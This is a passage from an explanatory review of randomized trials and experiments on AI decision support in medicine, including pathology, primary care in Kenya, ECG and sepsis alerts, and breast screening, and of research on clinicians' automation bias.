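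Some trials have found even larger gains. In one reported by CW Pakistan, 58 Pakistani physicians scored 71 percent with GPT-4o and 43 percent with conventional resources. Bentegeac and colleagues note that the physicians had first taken a course on using AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) found that students gave the right diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time with ChatGPT-4o, compared with 32.4 percent without it. Students using the model also did better than the model alone, a rare example of synergy, though the study included just 68 students and three cases. As the accuracy formula predicts, a good AI tends to help most where people score badly on their own.

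### AI-assisted lung pathology

A trial of an image model gives much larger counts of corrected and new errors. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, tested PulmoFoundation, which examines digital slides of lung tissue and is not an LLM. In a crossover design, eight pathologists each read 658 cases twice, once with the AI's prediction and once without it, in random order and at least four weeks apart. This produced 5,264 pairs of readings.

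Pathologists' accuracy rose from 83.2 percent without the AI to 91.7 percent with it, and their median reading time fell from 95 to 76 seconds. Those with less than five years' experience in the specialty gained 12.5 points, while more experienced pathologists gained 4.4. In 477 pairs, the pathologist was wrong alone and right with the AI. In 32, the pathologist was right alone and wrong with the AI, but the wrong answer matched a wrong AI prediction in only 12 of those. The other 20 may just reflect normal variation in how a person reads the same slide twice, as presumably do some of the 477 corrections.

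When PulmoFoundation was wrong, the pathologist gave the same wrong answer in 93 of 120 readings (77.5 percent). As in the voice study, most of these answers had also been wrong without the AI (81 of 93).

In these readings, the AI was right 97.7 percent of the time, 6 points more than the pathologists who had its help. The published figures imply that pathologists rejected a right prediction about 340 times and gave the right answer against a wrong prediction 26 times. Overriding the AI therefore caused far more errors than it prevented, while the AI itself introduced few. However, the AI got only 15 of the 658 cases wrong, which is a small basis for judging how pathologists would handle its errors in routine work.

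### What the meta-analysis adds

Wang and colleagues, who estimated a pooled gain of about 5 points in diagnosis and management scores, found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies of clinicians working with LLMs up to June 2025. None of their main pooled results used more than three studies. For diagnostic accuracy, they pooled two studies and estimated that clinicians with an LLM were right 1.59 times as often as those without one. The 95 percent interval for this risk ratio ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is too wide to show whether LLMs improved or reduced accuracy.

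Across the three studies that measured time, the average difference was 0.4 minutes, with an interval extending more than four minutes in either direction. About 70 percent of the variation among the studies reflected real differences rather than chance. This fits the individual trials, where AI advice slowed physicians on management cases and sped up pathologists. LLMs improved the quality of clinical documentation, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26 to 36 percent. A clinician who saves time by accepting a well-written draft could easily leave such errors in the record.

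### The limits of vignette studies

Researchers have good reasons to avoid easy cases, since everybody would score well on them. Goh and colleagues (2024) left out cases with few plausible diagnoses and extremely rare cases, and the Madrid study deliberately used hard ones. Most patients in primary care have more ordinary problems, so AI advice has fewer errors to correct there and more chances to distract. Choosing cases can also exclude the AI's mistakes. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), emergency physicians read chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, and the AI was right about every image. Such a study can measure how often people accept correct advice, but it can't detect automation bias.

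A written case is also much tidier than a real patient, because someone has already decided which facts belong in it. Even small choices of wording matter. Goh and colleagues replaced "livedo reticularis" with "purple, red, lacy rash" because the medical term points too strongly to certain diseases. A doctor at the bedside would first have to notice the rash. Tidy cases probably favor the AI, which depends on what someone has written down. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of LLMs in medicine, in which the models beat humans in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic.

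More recent evidence suggests that messy records are not a great obstacle in themselves. Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the actual records of 79 emergency department cases. Using only what was available when the patient arrived, o1 named the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8 percent of cases, compared with 54.4 and 48.1 percent for two experienced physicians who worked from the records. But clinicians had written those records after seeing the patient. The test also assessed the AI alone, so it doesn't show whether a doctor in a busy emergency department would have used its advice well.

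A wrong answer on a vignette has no consequences for the physician or a patient, and it is hard to know which way this biases the results. Physicians responsible for a real patient might check the advice more carefully than volunteers who receive little or no pay, or they might follow it more readily because doing so is easier to defend afterward. They would also be more tired and be interrupted more often.

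Scoring is another problem, because answers that mention many things tend to score higher. In the diagnosis trial, a physician who thought of a relevant finding but didn't write it down lost points, which could explain part of GPT-4's 16-point lead. In the management trial, wrong statements lost no points, and scores rose by about 0.3 points for every 100 characters. When Goh and colleagues (2025) adjusted for length, the benefit of GPT-4 shrank from 6.5 to 3.7 points. This adjustment may be too large, since some answers were longer because they contained more good ideas. Reviewers also found little difference between the groups in potential for harm, and judged that about 8 percent of answers in each carried a risk of severe harm.

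The results from Brodeur and colleagues suggest that a more complete answer is not necessarily safer. On a 10-point scale for documenting reasoning, o1-preview got full marks in 78 of 80 responses and experienced physicians in 28 of 80. But the model's advantage in listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss was not statistically significant.

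## Do patients do better when their clinicians get AI advice?

Correct advice in a clinic helps the patient only if several other things happen, whereas a correct answer to a written case scores points immediately. The clinician has to see the advice in time, accept it, and order the test or treatment. The patient then has to get the treatment, which may mean paying for it or coming back next week, and it has to work better than what they would have had otherwise.

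The losses along this chain multiply. Suppose an AI can point out something the clinician would have missed in 100 of every 1,000 visits. If clinicians see 80 percent of this advice and accept 60 percent of what they see, and patients receive 80 percent of what the clinicians accept, about 38 patients get different care. If that care prevents a bad outcome for one in five of them, about 8 patients in 1,000 do better. These rates are invented but not especially pessimistic, and a trial would still need many thousands of patients to detect the benefit.

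Clinicians often don't use the advice. A 2022 meta-analysis by Kouri and colleagues found that the average uptake of decision support was 34 percent, according to the blog Healthcare Economist. Only about one in eight otherwise eligible studies had measured uptake.

AI advice can also fail to help patients when they don't get the recommended follow-up. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a systematic review, describes an English trial with 23,745 participants. A machine learning model identified people at high risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, so that clinics could test them. Doctors diagnosed it or a related condition in 5.6 percent of high-risk people in the screening group and 4.9 percent in the comparison group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among those who had the test, the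 figure was 9.4 percent. People who turn up for a test differ from those who don't, so this last comparison isn't fair, but it suggests that much of the possible benefit was lost because some high-risk people were never tested.

When AI advice changes a clinician's decision, whether the patient does better depends on the illness and the treatment rather than on the AI. An early antibiotic can save someone with a severe bacterial infection but won't help if the infection is viral.

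### What older decision support achieved

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) combined 122 controlled trials of tools inside electronic records, with about 1.2 million patients. The tools ranged from drug allergy warnings to clinical prediction rules. On average, they raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical comparison group, 39 percent of patients received that care, so a typical tool would raise the share to about 45 percent.

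Thirty of the trials also reported a clinical endpoint, such as reaching a blood pressure target, returning to hospital or dying. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.7 points worse to 1.9 points better. The two averages come from different sets of trials, so they can't be used to calculate how much health improves when care does. They are still a useful baseline for judging AI, since earlier alerts fell far short of halving the number of bad outcomes.

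Some tools did much better than average. A quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 points or more, and one reported 62. Gains were about 5 points larger where clinicians had to record a reason for not following the advice, and about 4 points larger where they could carry out the recommended action from within the tool. But the trials also differed in other ways, so these features may not have caused the larger gains. Trials in children's care and trials where few patients had been getting the recommended care also reported larger gains, but accounting for both factors barely reduced the variation between trials. Smaller trials reported larger gains too, which is often a sign that small trials with disappointing results went unpublished.

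### The Kenyan trial

Agweyu and colleagues tested an LLM tool, AI Consult, in live care. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda Health clinics. They randomized the 103 clinical officers rather than the patients, because what an officer learned from AI Consult with one patient could affect how they treated the next. Research assistants who did not know each patient's group phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event, also without knowing the patient's group.

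Treatment failed in 2.2 percent of patients with AI and 2.0 percent without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the interval includes 1, so the result is also consistent with no difference.

An invented example shows how both can be true. At one clinic, treatment fails for 4 percent of patients without AI and 3 percent with it. At another, it fails for 1 percent without AI and 0.8 percent with it. The AI helps at both clinics, but suppose the AI group has 3,000 patients from the first and 1,000 from the second, while the comparison group has 1,000 from the first and 3,000 from the second. Treatment then fails for 98 of the 4,000 patients with AI (2.5 percent) and 70 of the 4,000 without it (1.8 percent). The AI looks harmful only because more of its patients came from the clinic with more failures. Statisticians call this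 Simpson's paradox.

The Kenyan groups were unbalanced in this way. Agweyu and colleagues describe randomizing officers in blocks of four, six or eight, but don't mention balancing the groups by clinic. Adjustment would reverse the result if failures were more common at the clinics that supplied most of the AI group, which is the most likely explanation.

The adjusted figure is more useful because it compares how patients fare with and without AI under similar circumstances. But it is hard to estimate precisely from 196 failures spread over 103 officers, or about two each. Agweyu and colleagues also estimated the effect at each clinic, and 14 of the 16 estimates favored AI. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average. The researchers also lost track of 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the comparison group,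 and this difference of 32 matters because each group had only about a hundred failures.

The overall results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, so the trial didn't establish whether AI Consult helps patients.

The trial was too small to settle whether patients do better when their clinicians get AI advice. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of treatment failure, from 2 percent to 1 percent. The interval narrowly rules out an effect that large. A rough calculation using their assumptions suggests that detecting a reduction of one fifth, from 2.0 to 1.6 percent, would take more than 50,000 patients. Hospitalization and death are rarer, and detecting modest effects on them could take more than 100,000 patients, according to the University of Birmingham's press release *AI clinical support tool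 improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

### Better notes and unheeded warnings

The tool changed what officers wrote. The expert panel found more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes written with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high (interval 1.25 to 2.34).

Specific decisions that the researchers could count changed much less. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76 percent of patients with a high fever in the AI group and 79 percent in the comparison group. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7 percent of eligible adults with AI and 5.5 percent without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the results for malaria drugs and malnourished children were also inconclusive. Some of these subgroups were small, so the study may have missed real changes. But the software also let officers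 copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the notes may have improved partly because of copied text rather than better care.

One exception was spending on antibiotics, which was about 15 US cents lower per patient with AI, after adjustment. The model cost about 4 cents per patient to run, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the system.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases.

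Officers rejected the advice outright in at most 232 of those 716 cases. In at least 484, the panel objected to the response even though the officer had followed the advice at least in part. For example, an officer might order the suggested test but still prescribe the antibiotic that the alert had questioned. A hospital that counts only whether clinicians "responded" to an alert would miss these cases.

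These judgments deserve some caution because the panel read the record, whereas the officer had met the patient and might have known that he couldn't afford the test. Physicians also disagree a good deal when they judge care from notes. When Korom and colleagues had two physicians rate the same visit at these clinics, the pairs agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than expected by chance. Even so, 716 is a large number, and much of AI Consult's possible benefit appears to have been lost after the advice reached the screen.

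### An earlier rollout in the same clinics

Korom and colleagues studied the same tool a few months earlier. From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the others, the software ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool then rated a sample of 5,666 visits. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors, 13 percent fewer treatment errors and 32 percent fewer history-taking errors among clinicians with AI Consult. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

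The tool did little at first. In the opening weeks, 35 to 40 percent of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then rewrote the software so that it responded in under three seconds on average. It also appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to promote the tool, coached individual clinicians, and told them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers' rate. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent among those without it. Clinicians with the tool made 4 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it in the first month, a difference that was not statistically significant, and 13 percent fewer in the following seven weeks.

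This is good evidence that the same model can have quite different effects depending on how an organization introduces it. It doesn't show which change mattered, because the faster software and the coaching came close together. Some clinicians may also have learned to write notes that the tool wouldn't flag, though the independent physicians also found fewer errors.

The results for patients were again inconclusive. On a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 38 percent of patients answered.

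Korom and colleagues also found that patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9 percent) than patients who had received only appropriate ones (12.3 percent). Some patients probably judged the visit by whether they got the medicine they wanted. If so, a tool that leads clinicians to withhold needless antibiotics could make some patient-reported outcomes look worse.

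AI advice can help patients only if clinicians see it. Reviewers judged two deaths from this period potentially preventable. In one, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw a clinician who did not have the tool, and the software ran silently, logging several red alerts that nobody could see. In the other, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen saw a clinician who did have it. The software produced red alerts recommending oxygen, but in those early weeks the alerts didn't reliably appear on the screen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

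The rollout may also have weakened the comparison in the later trial. Agweyu and colleagues began enrolling patients at the same clinic chain four days after the rollout ended, so many officers in their comparison group had presumably just spent weeks using AI Consult. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians with the tool began to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which the tool's first response included a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent. If officers kept these habits after losing the tool, the trial's two groups would have been more alike than intended.

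### An alert that reduced deaths

In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, the cardiologist Eric Topol reviewed all 88 randomized trials of medical AI published before 2024 and found none that measured survival as its main outcome. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported the first that did, with 15,965 patients and 39 physicians at two hospitals in Taiwan. The trial tested a model that reads an ordinary electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and estimates the patient's risk of dying.

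When the risk was high, the physician received a warning to "intensively attend to the patient's conditions", according to The Educated Patient's *ECG alerts powered by AI could reduce deadly cardiac events*. The warning included no diagnosis or treatment recommendation.

Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients in the alert group and 4.3 percent in the comparison group had died, a difference of about seven deaths per 1,000 patients. This is a large benefit for a test that hospitals already perform. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83 (interval 0.70 to 0.99). Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk tracings, for whom the hazard ratio was 0.69. High-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care than similar patients in the comparison group, as we would expect if the alert worked by directing physicians' attention to the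 right people.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this one trial. The confidence interval almost reaches 1, and Lin and colleagues say that exactly how the alert reduced deaths is unclear. In a secondary result, 0.2 percent of high-risk patients died of heart causes with the alert and 2.4 percent without it. If about a tenth of patients were high-risk, as the paper indicates, that is roughly 2 deaths against 19. A message asking physicians to pay attention is unlikely to prevent nine in ten cardiac deaths, so chance probably exaggerated the difference. Many of the researchers could also profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system adopt the tool.

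A similar alert had no such effect. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a randomized trial in which AI looked for signs that hospital patients' hearts were pumping too little blood, which an ultrasound scan can confirm. In the AI group, 17.1 percent of patients had the scan, compared with 17.3 percent in the other group, and the hazard ratio for death was 1.00. These were secondary outcomes, but the advice evidently didn't lead physicians to order more scans, so it had little chance of saving lives that way.

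In a US trial of the same idea, with 22,641 primary care patients, the advice was harder to ignore. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* explains that clinicians received an email suggesting the scan, then more emails if they neither ordered it nor gave a reason. Doctors newly diagnosed a weak heart in 2.1 percent of patients when clinicians had the AI and 1.6 percent when they did not. Earlier diagnosis should help, because effective drugs exist, but a higher diagnosis rate does not in itself show that patients did better.

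### Sepsis alerts and the question of cause

An alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, could save lives by prompting early treatment, but only if it is accurate. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports an independent validation of a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic records, that many hospitals had installed. The model missed about two-thirds of patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33 percent), and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct. A validation like this can show that an alert is unlikely to help, but it can't show that a more accurate alert helps patients, because it doesn't change anyone's care.

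Research on sepsis alerts often stops at that stage. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* covered 11 studies, and only three measured what happened after a hospital switched the alert on. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) searched up to the end of May 2026 for studies comparing AI tools with usual care or an earlier period, and found nine. The table draws on these reviews and on *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*. The first system in the table warns of any serious deterioration, and the others warn of sepsis.

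| System | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advance Alert Monitor, 19 US hospitals | Hospitals with the system and hospitals still waiting for it | Risk of death within 30 days of an alert 16 percent lower |
| TREWS, five US hospitals | Patients whose alert a clinician acted on within three hours and other patients with alerts | Deaths in hospital 3.3 percentage points lower |
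| Alert to emergency nurses, US | Patients after its introduction and the outcomes expected from earlier trends | Deaths from sepsis in hospital 1.9 percentage points lower |
| Alert that also notified a pharmacist, one US hospital | Randomly assigned patients | Antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0; 24.1 days alive and out of hospital instead of 22.5, out of 28 |
| Alert in a Thai emergency department | Randomly assigned groups | Antibiotics within an hour for 68 percent instead of about 60 |

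The reductions in deaths all come from the three studies without random assignment. In the TREWS study, which monitored more than 590,000 patient encounters, each patient's group depended on how quickly clinicians responded to the alert. Clinicians may have responded fastest when the sepsis was obvious and easy to treat. A ward that leaves an alert unanswered for four hours may also be short of staff, and its patients may do worse for that reason. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

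Every patient in the TREWS comparison had an alert, so even with perfect adjustment, the study can suggest only that a quick response is better than a slow one. It can't show whether patients do better with the alert than without it, since clinicians might have recognized many of the same cases on their own.

The other two designs come closer to answering that question. A before-and-after study compares care with and without the alert, but anything else that changed at the same time, such as staffing or a training campaign, can produce the same result. A staggered introduction is stronger because hospitals still waiting for the alert show what would have happened without it, provided they resemble the hospitals that got it first. Random assignment also accounts for differences nobody has thought to measure, so the last two rows provide the strongest evidence, although their results are modest.

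These trials do show that alerts can speed up treatment. In the trial with the pharmacist, patients also gained something they would notice, an extra day and a half alive and out of hospital, but the trial included only 598 patients at one hospital. The review by Taj and colleagues found no randomized trial in which a sepsis alert reduced deaths. The only randomized study it included that showed a mortality benefit was the Taiwanese electrocardiogram trial.

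### A chatbot that prepares the visit

AI can also advise a clinician by interviewing the patient first. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested this at two hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without a referral. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot called PreA, which asked about their symptoms and wrote the specialist a report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Tao and colleagues randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA alone, to use it with help from staff, or to see the specialist without it.

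Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA alone, 29 percent less than the 4.41 minutes without it. Patients who used it found communication easier, and specialists rated the coordination of care at 3.69 out of 5, compared with 1.73 without it. The last comparison gave PreA an advantage, because the report in the comparison group contained only the patient's age and sex. Patients also knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have affected their ratings.

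Tao and colleagues then looked for signs that specialists had just adopted PreA's conclusions. They found no detectable difference between the groups in the specialists' notes on history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They take this as evidence against automation bias, but it is equally evidence that the advice changed few decisions. If specialists diagnosed and treated patients much the same way with or without PreA, its benefit was saved time and easier conversations. Those are useful in a hospital where a specialist sees more than 20 patients in a shift, but the trial didn't measure whether patients' health improved.

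### Breast screening

The largest of these randomized trials is MASAI, in which 105,934 Swedish women had mammograms with or without AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening round (or within two years of a woman's last screening). These tend to be more aggressive, so a good screening program should leave few of them.

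Women screened with AI support had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI support was not much worse than standard screening, which they defined as a rate no more than 20 percent higher. The upper end of the confidence interval is 18 percent higher, just within that limit. The trial therefore established that AI support was about as good as standard screening or better, but the 12 percent reduction could be due to chance.

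Sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups, so radiologists found more cancers without recalling more healthy women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that detected cancers increased by 29 percent and radiologists' reading fell by 44 percent.

These figures don't show how much women gained from the extra detection. Lund University reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Combined with the two sensitivities, these counts imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Radiologists found about 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared in the following two years. Some of the other 65 would probably have appeared later, and earlier treatment may have helped those women. Others might never have caused harm. The same doubt applies to colonoscopy. Hall (2025),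 in *Meta-Analysis Examines Impact of AI in Radiology for Cancer Detection*, describes a meta-analysis in which AI increased the detection of adenomas, growths that can become cancer, by 22 percent but had no significant effect on the detection of advanced adenomas.

MASAI also tested more than advice. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software advised radiologists by marking suspicious areas on the images. It also gave each mammogram a risk score that determined, without case-by-case approval from a radiologist, whether one radiologist or two would read it. Readings fell by 44 percent, which implies that close to nine in ten women had a single reader.

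The AI group received the marks and the triage together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The marks may have helped radiologists see more, or radiologists may have searched an image more carefully when they knew the software had rated it high-risk. The result supports using AI to allocate radiologists' time while people still decide whom to recall. It is weaker evidence for adding AI marks to a screening program that keeps two readers for everyone.

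### What separates the successes from the null results

A common explanation is that AI helps most with images. *Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) pooled five randomized trials and found a small average gain in accuracy (standardized difference 0.18, interval 0.003 to 0.362). Without the trial that had the largest effect, the interval includes zero. The gain was 0.38 in radiology but only 0.01 in emergency medicine and 0.02 in general medicine. The researchers suggest that reading an image is a better-defined task than working out what is wrong with a patient.

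That explanation is plausible, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. Emergency medicine and general medicine had one trial each, and the emergency trial tested an AI that reads chest X-rays, so its near-zero result counts against the explanation. The averages are also inconsistent. Four imaging trials averaged 0.38, and adding one trial of 58 physicians supposedly lowered the overall average to 0.18, a larger drop than such a small trial could cause. All five trials date from 2023 or earlier, and the pooled outcome was accuracy rather than patients' health.

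*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* is a broader review of 54 randomized trials published up to January 2026. In 17 of them, AI that interprets images and signals consistently improved diagnostic accuracy. The 15 trials of prediction and decision support had mixed results, which depended on how well the tool fitted into clinicians' work. The review counted trials as positive partly according to their authors' interpretation, which probably makes the results look better than they are.

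The patients' level of risk explains at least part of the difference between the results in Taiwan and Kenya, because even very good advice prevents few bad outcomes among people who would mostly have recovered anyway. In the Taiwanese comparison group, 4.3 percent of patients died within 90 days, and the alert identified the roughly one-tenth of patients at highest risk. In Kenya, only about 2 percent had a treatment failure of any kind, and the researchers had excluded patients who needed emergency care.

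The Taiwanese model may also have given physicians new information, because it found a pattern in the tracing that most of them presumably couldn't read themselves. AI Consult worked from what the officer had typed, so it could catch an oversight or suggest a further question but couldn't detect a sign that nobody had recorded.

Taj and colleagues conclude that benefit appears to depend on who receives an alert and what they do with it as much as on the model's accuracy. In several of the more successful systems, someone had a specific job. With Advance Alert Monitor, nurses at a remote site reviewed the scores hourly, and in the US sepsis trial a pharmacist received the notification along with the emergency team. But a clear next step is not always necessary. The Taiwanese alert has the best evidence of saving lives, and it went to a physician whose only instruction was to pay close attention.

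These comparisons are between trials with different patients, tools and outcomes. Even with 122 trials, Kwan and colleagues couldn't explain why some older systems did much better than others. A hospital could learn more by giving all its clinicians the same model and randomly varying who receives the alert, or whether anyone follows it up.

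## Why do professionals follow wrong advice and reject right advice?

In the dermatology study, physicians who had the right answer gave it up about a third of the time when CORA was wrong. Physicians who had the wrong answer rejected CORA's right answer about a third of the time. A general tendency to trust or distrust AI can't explain both mistakes. Psychologists have proposed more specific causes, drawing first on evidence from aviation.

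### Automation bias in the cockpit

By the 1990s, computers in airliners were choosing fuel-efficient routes and detecting faults. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots using these systems in simulated flights. They defined automation bias as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A pilot with this bias relies on the computer's message instead of checking the instruments.

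Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that shows how large the effect can be. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

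Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The aid still prevented more errors than it caused, since students with it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it.

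One proposed explanation is that people who expect the aid to be right skip checking its advice because checking takes effort. But students with the aid found the task just as hard as students without it and tracked the target no better, so they don't seem to have put any saved effort into the rest of the task.

A related explanation is that people who get advice from a computer search less for other evidence. In another study, Skitka tested whether people overlook the evidence against the computer or see it and dismiss it. Seventy students imagined a flight in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed a fault in the other. The questions stated how reliable each source was. The students mostly chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people who follow wrong instructions have usually failed to look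 at the other evidence. However, these students had all the evidence in front of them and no other work to do. In other experiments, some people followed wrong advice even after seeing all the evidence they needed to reject it, so searching less can't be the whole explanation.

People may also feel that the machine shares responsibility for the result. Students who said the aid let them "off-load responsibility" followed more of its wrong instructions. This is only a correlation, and the students may have come up with that explanation afterward. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites better evidence from flight simulations, in which making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy could reduce automation bias. Adding a second person did not help in Skitka's study, where 48 pairs of students made about as many errors as 48 students who worked alone.

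Anchoring differs because an anchored person does consider the evidence. They start from the AI's answer and adjust it too little. A radiologist who sees the AI's "probably benign" before the image may examine the image carefully and still judge a finding more likely to be benign than they otherwise would have.

When professionals change an answer after seeing AI advice, they may have looked again at the evidence or simply deferred to the AI, and the final answer doesn't show which. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed their reading of a mammogram after seeing AI output. They reported that the AI had pointed out a finding they had missed about as often as they reported trusting it over their own judgment. When only their confidence changed, trust was the main reason they gave.

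Automation bias also occurs in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary drugs.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Real AI errors are too rare to study easily, so researchers often give participants wrong advice on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into categories by level of suspicion, with suggestions they were told came from an AI. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms. Accuracy was about 80 percent when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and 45.5 percent among the most experienced.

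A fall that large is hard to explain without automation bias, but it doesn't measure the harm exactly. The radiologists did not read the same mammograms without advice, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have misjudged anyway.

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

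These physicians scored 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for those who received unaltered recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). If all the harm came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Because every physician had AI advice, the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians can learn that an AI is wrong by seeing which patients recover. In two experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as hardly sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because both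 groups responded to the drug in the same way.

| | Drug works | Drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Hardly sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "hardly sensitive" | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

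Physicians followed the AI's labels when they chose whom to treat, and after 60 patients they still thought the drug worked better in the "highly sensitive" group. The AI's effect is the gap of about 20 points between their ratings for the two groups. But physicians also gave the useless drug a rating of 47 for patients the AI had said it would hardly help, so their belief that it worked at all has another cause. When 70 percent of patients recover with or without a drug, anyone who prescribes it will see many recoveries.

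The labels also affected the evidence that physicians gathered. In the second experiment, physicians gave the drug to about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only about seven untreated, too few to show clearly that untreated patients did just as well. A clinician who follows an AI's advice on whom to treat could have the same difficulty discovering that the advice is wrong.

In these experiments, physicians knew nothing about the disease and saw only the label and the outcome. Trusting the label was reasonable at first, but less so after dozens of patients. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, in a version that didn't attribute the labels to AI. So physicians may have deferred to an official-looking classification rather than to AI in particular.

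*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a real model's mistakes instead of planted ones. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate. The AI was highly accurate on only about half of the images. In each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

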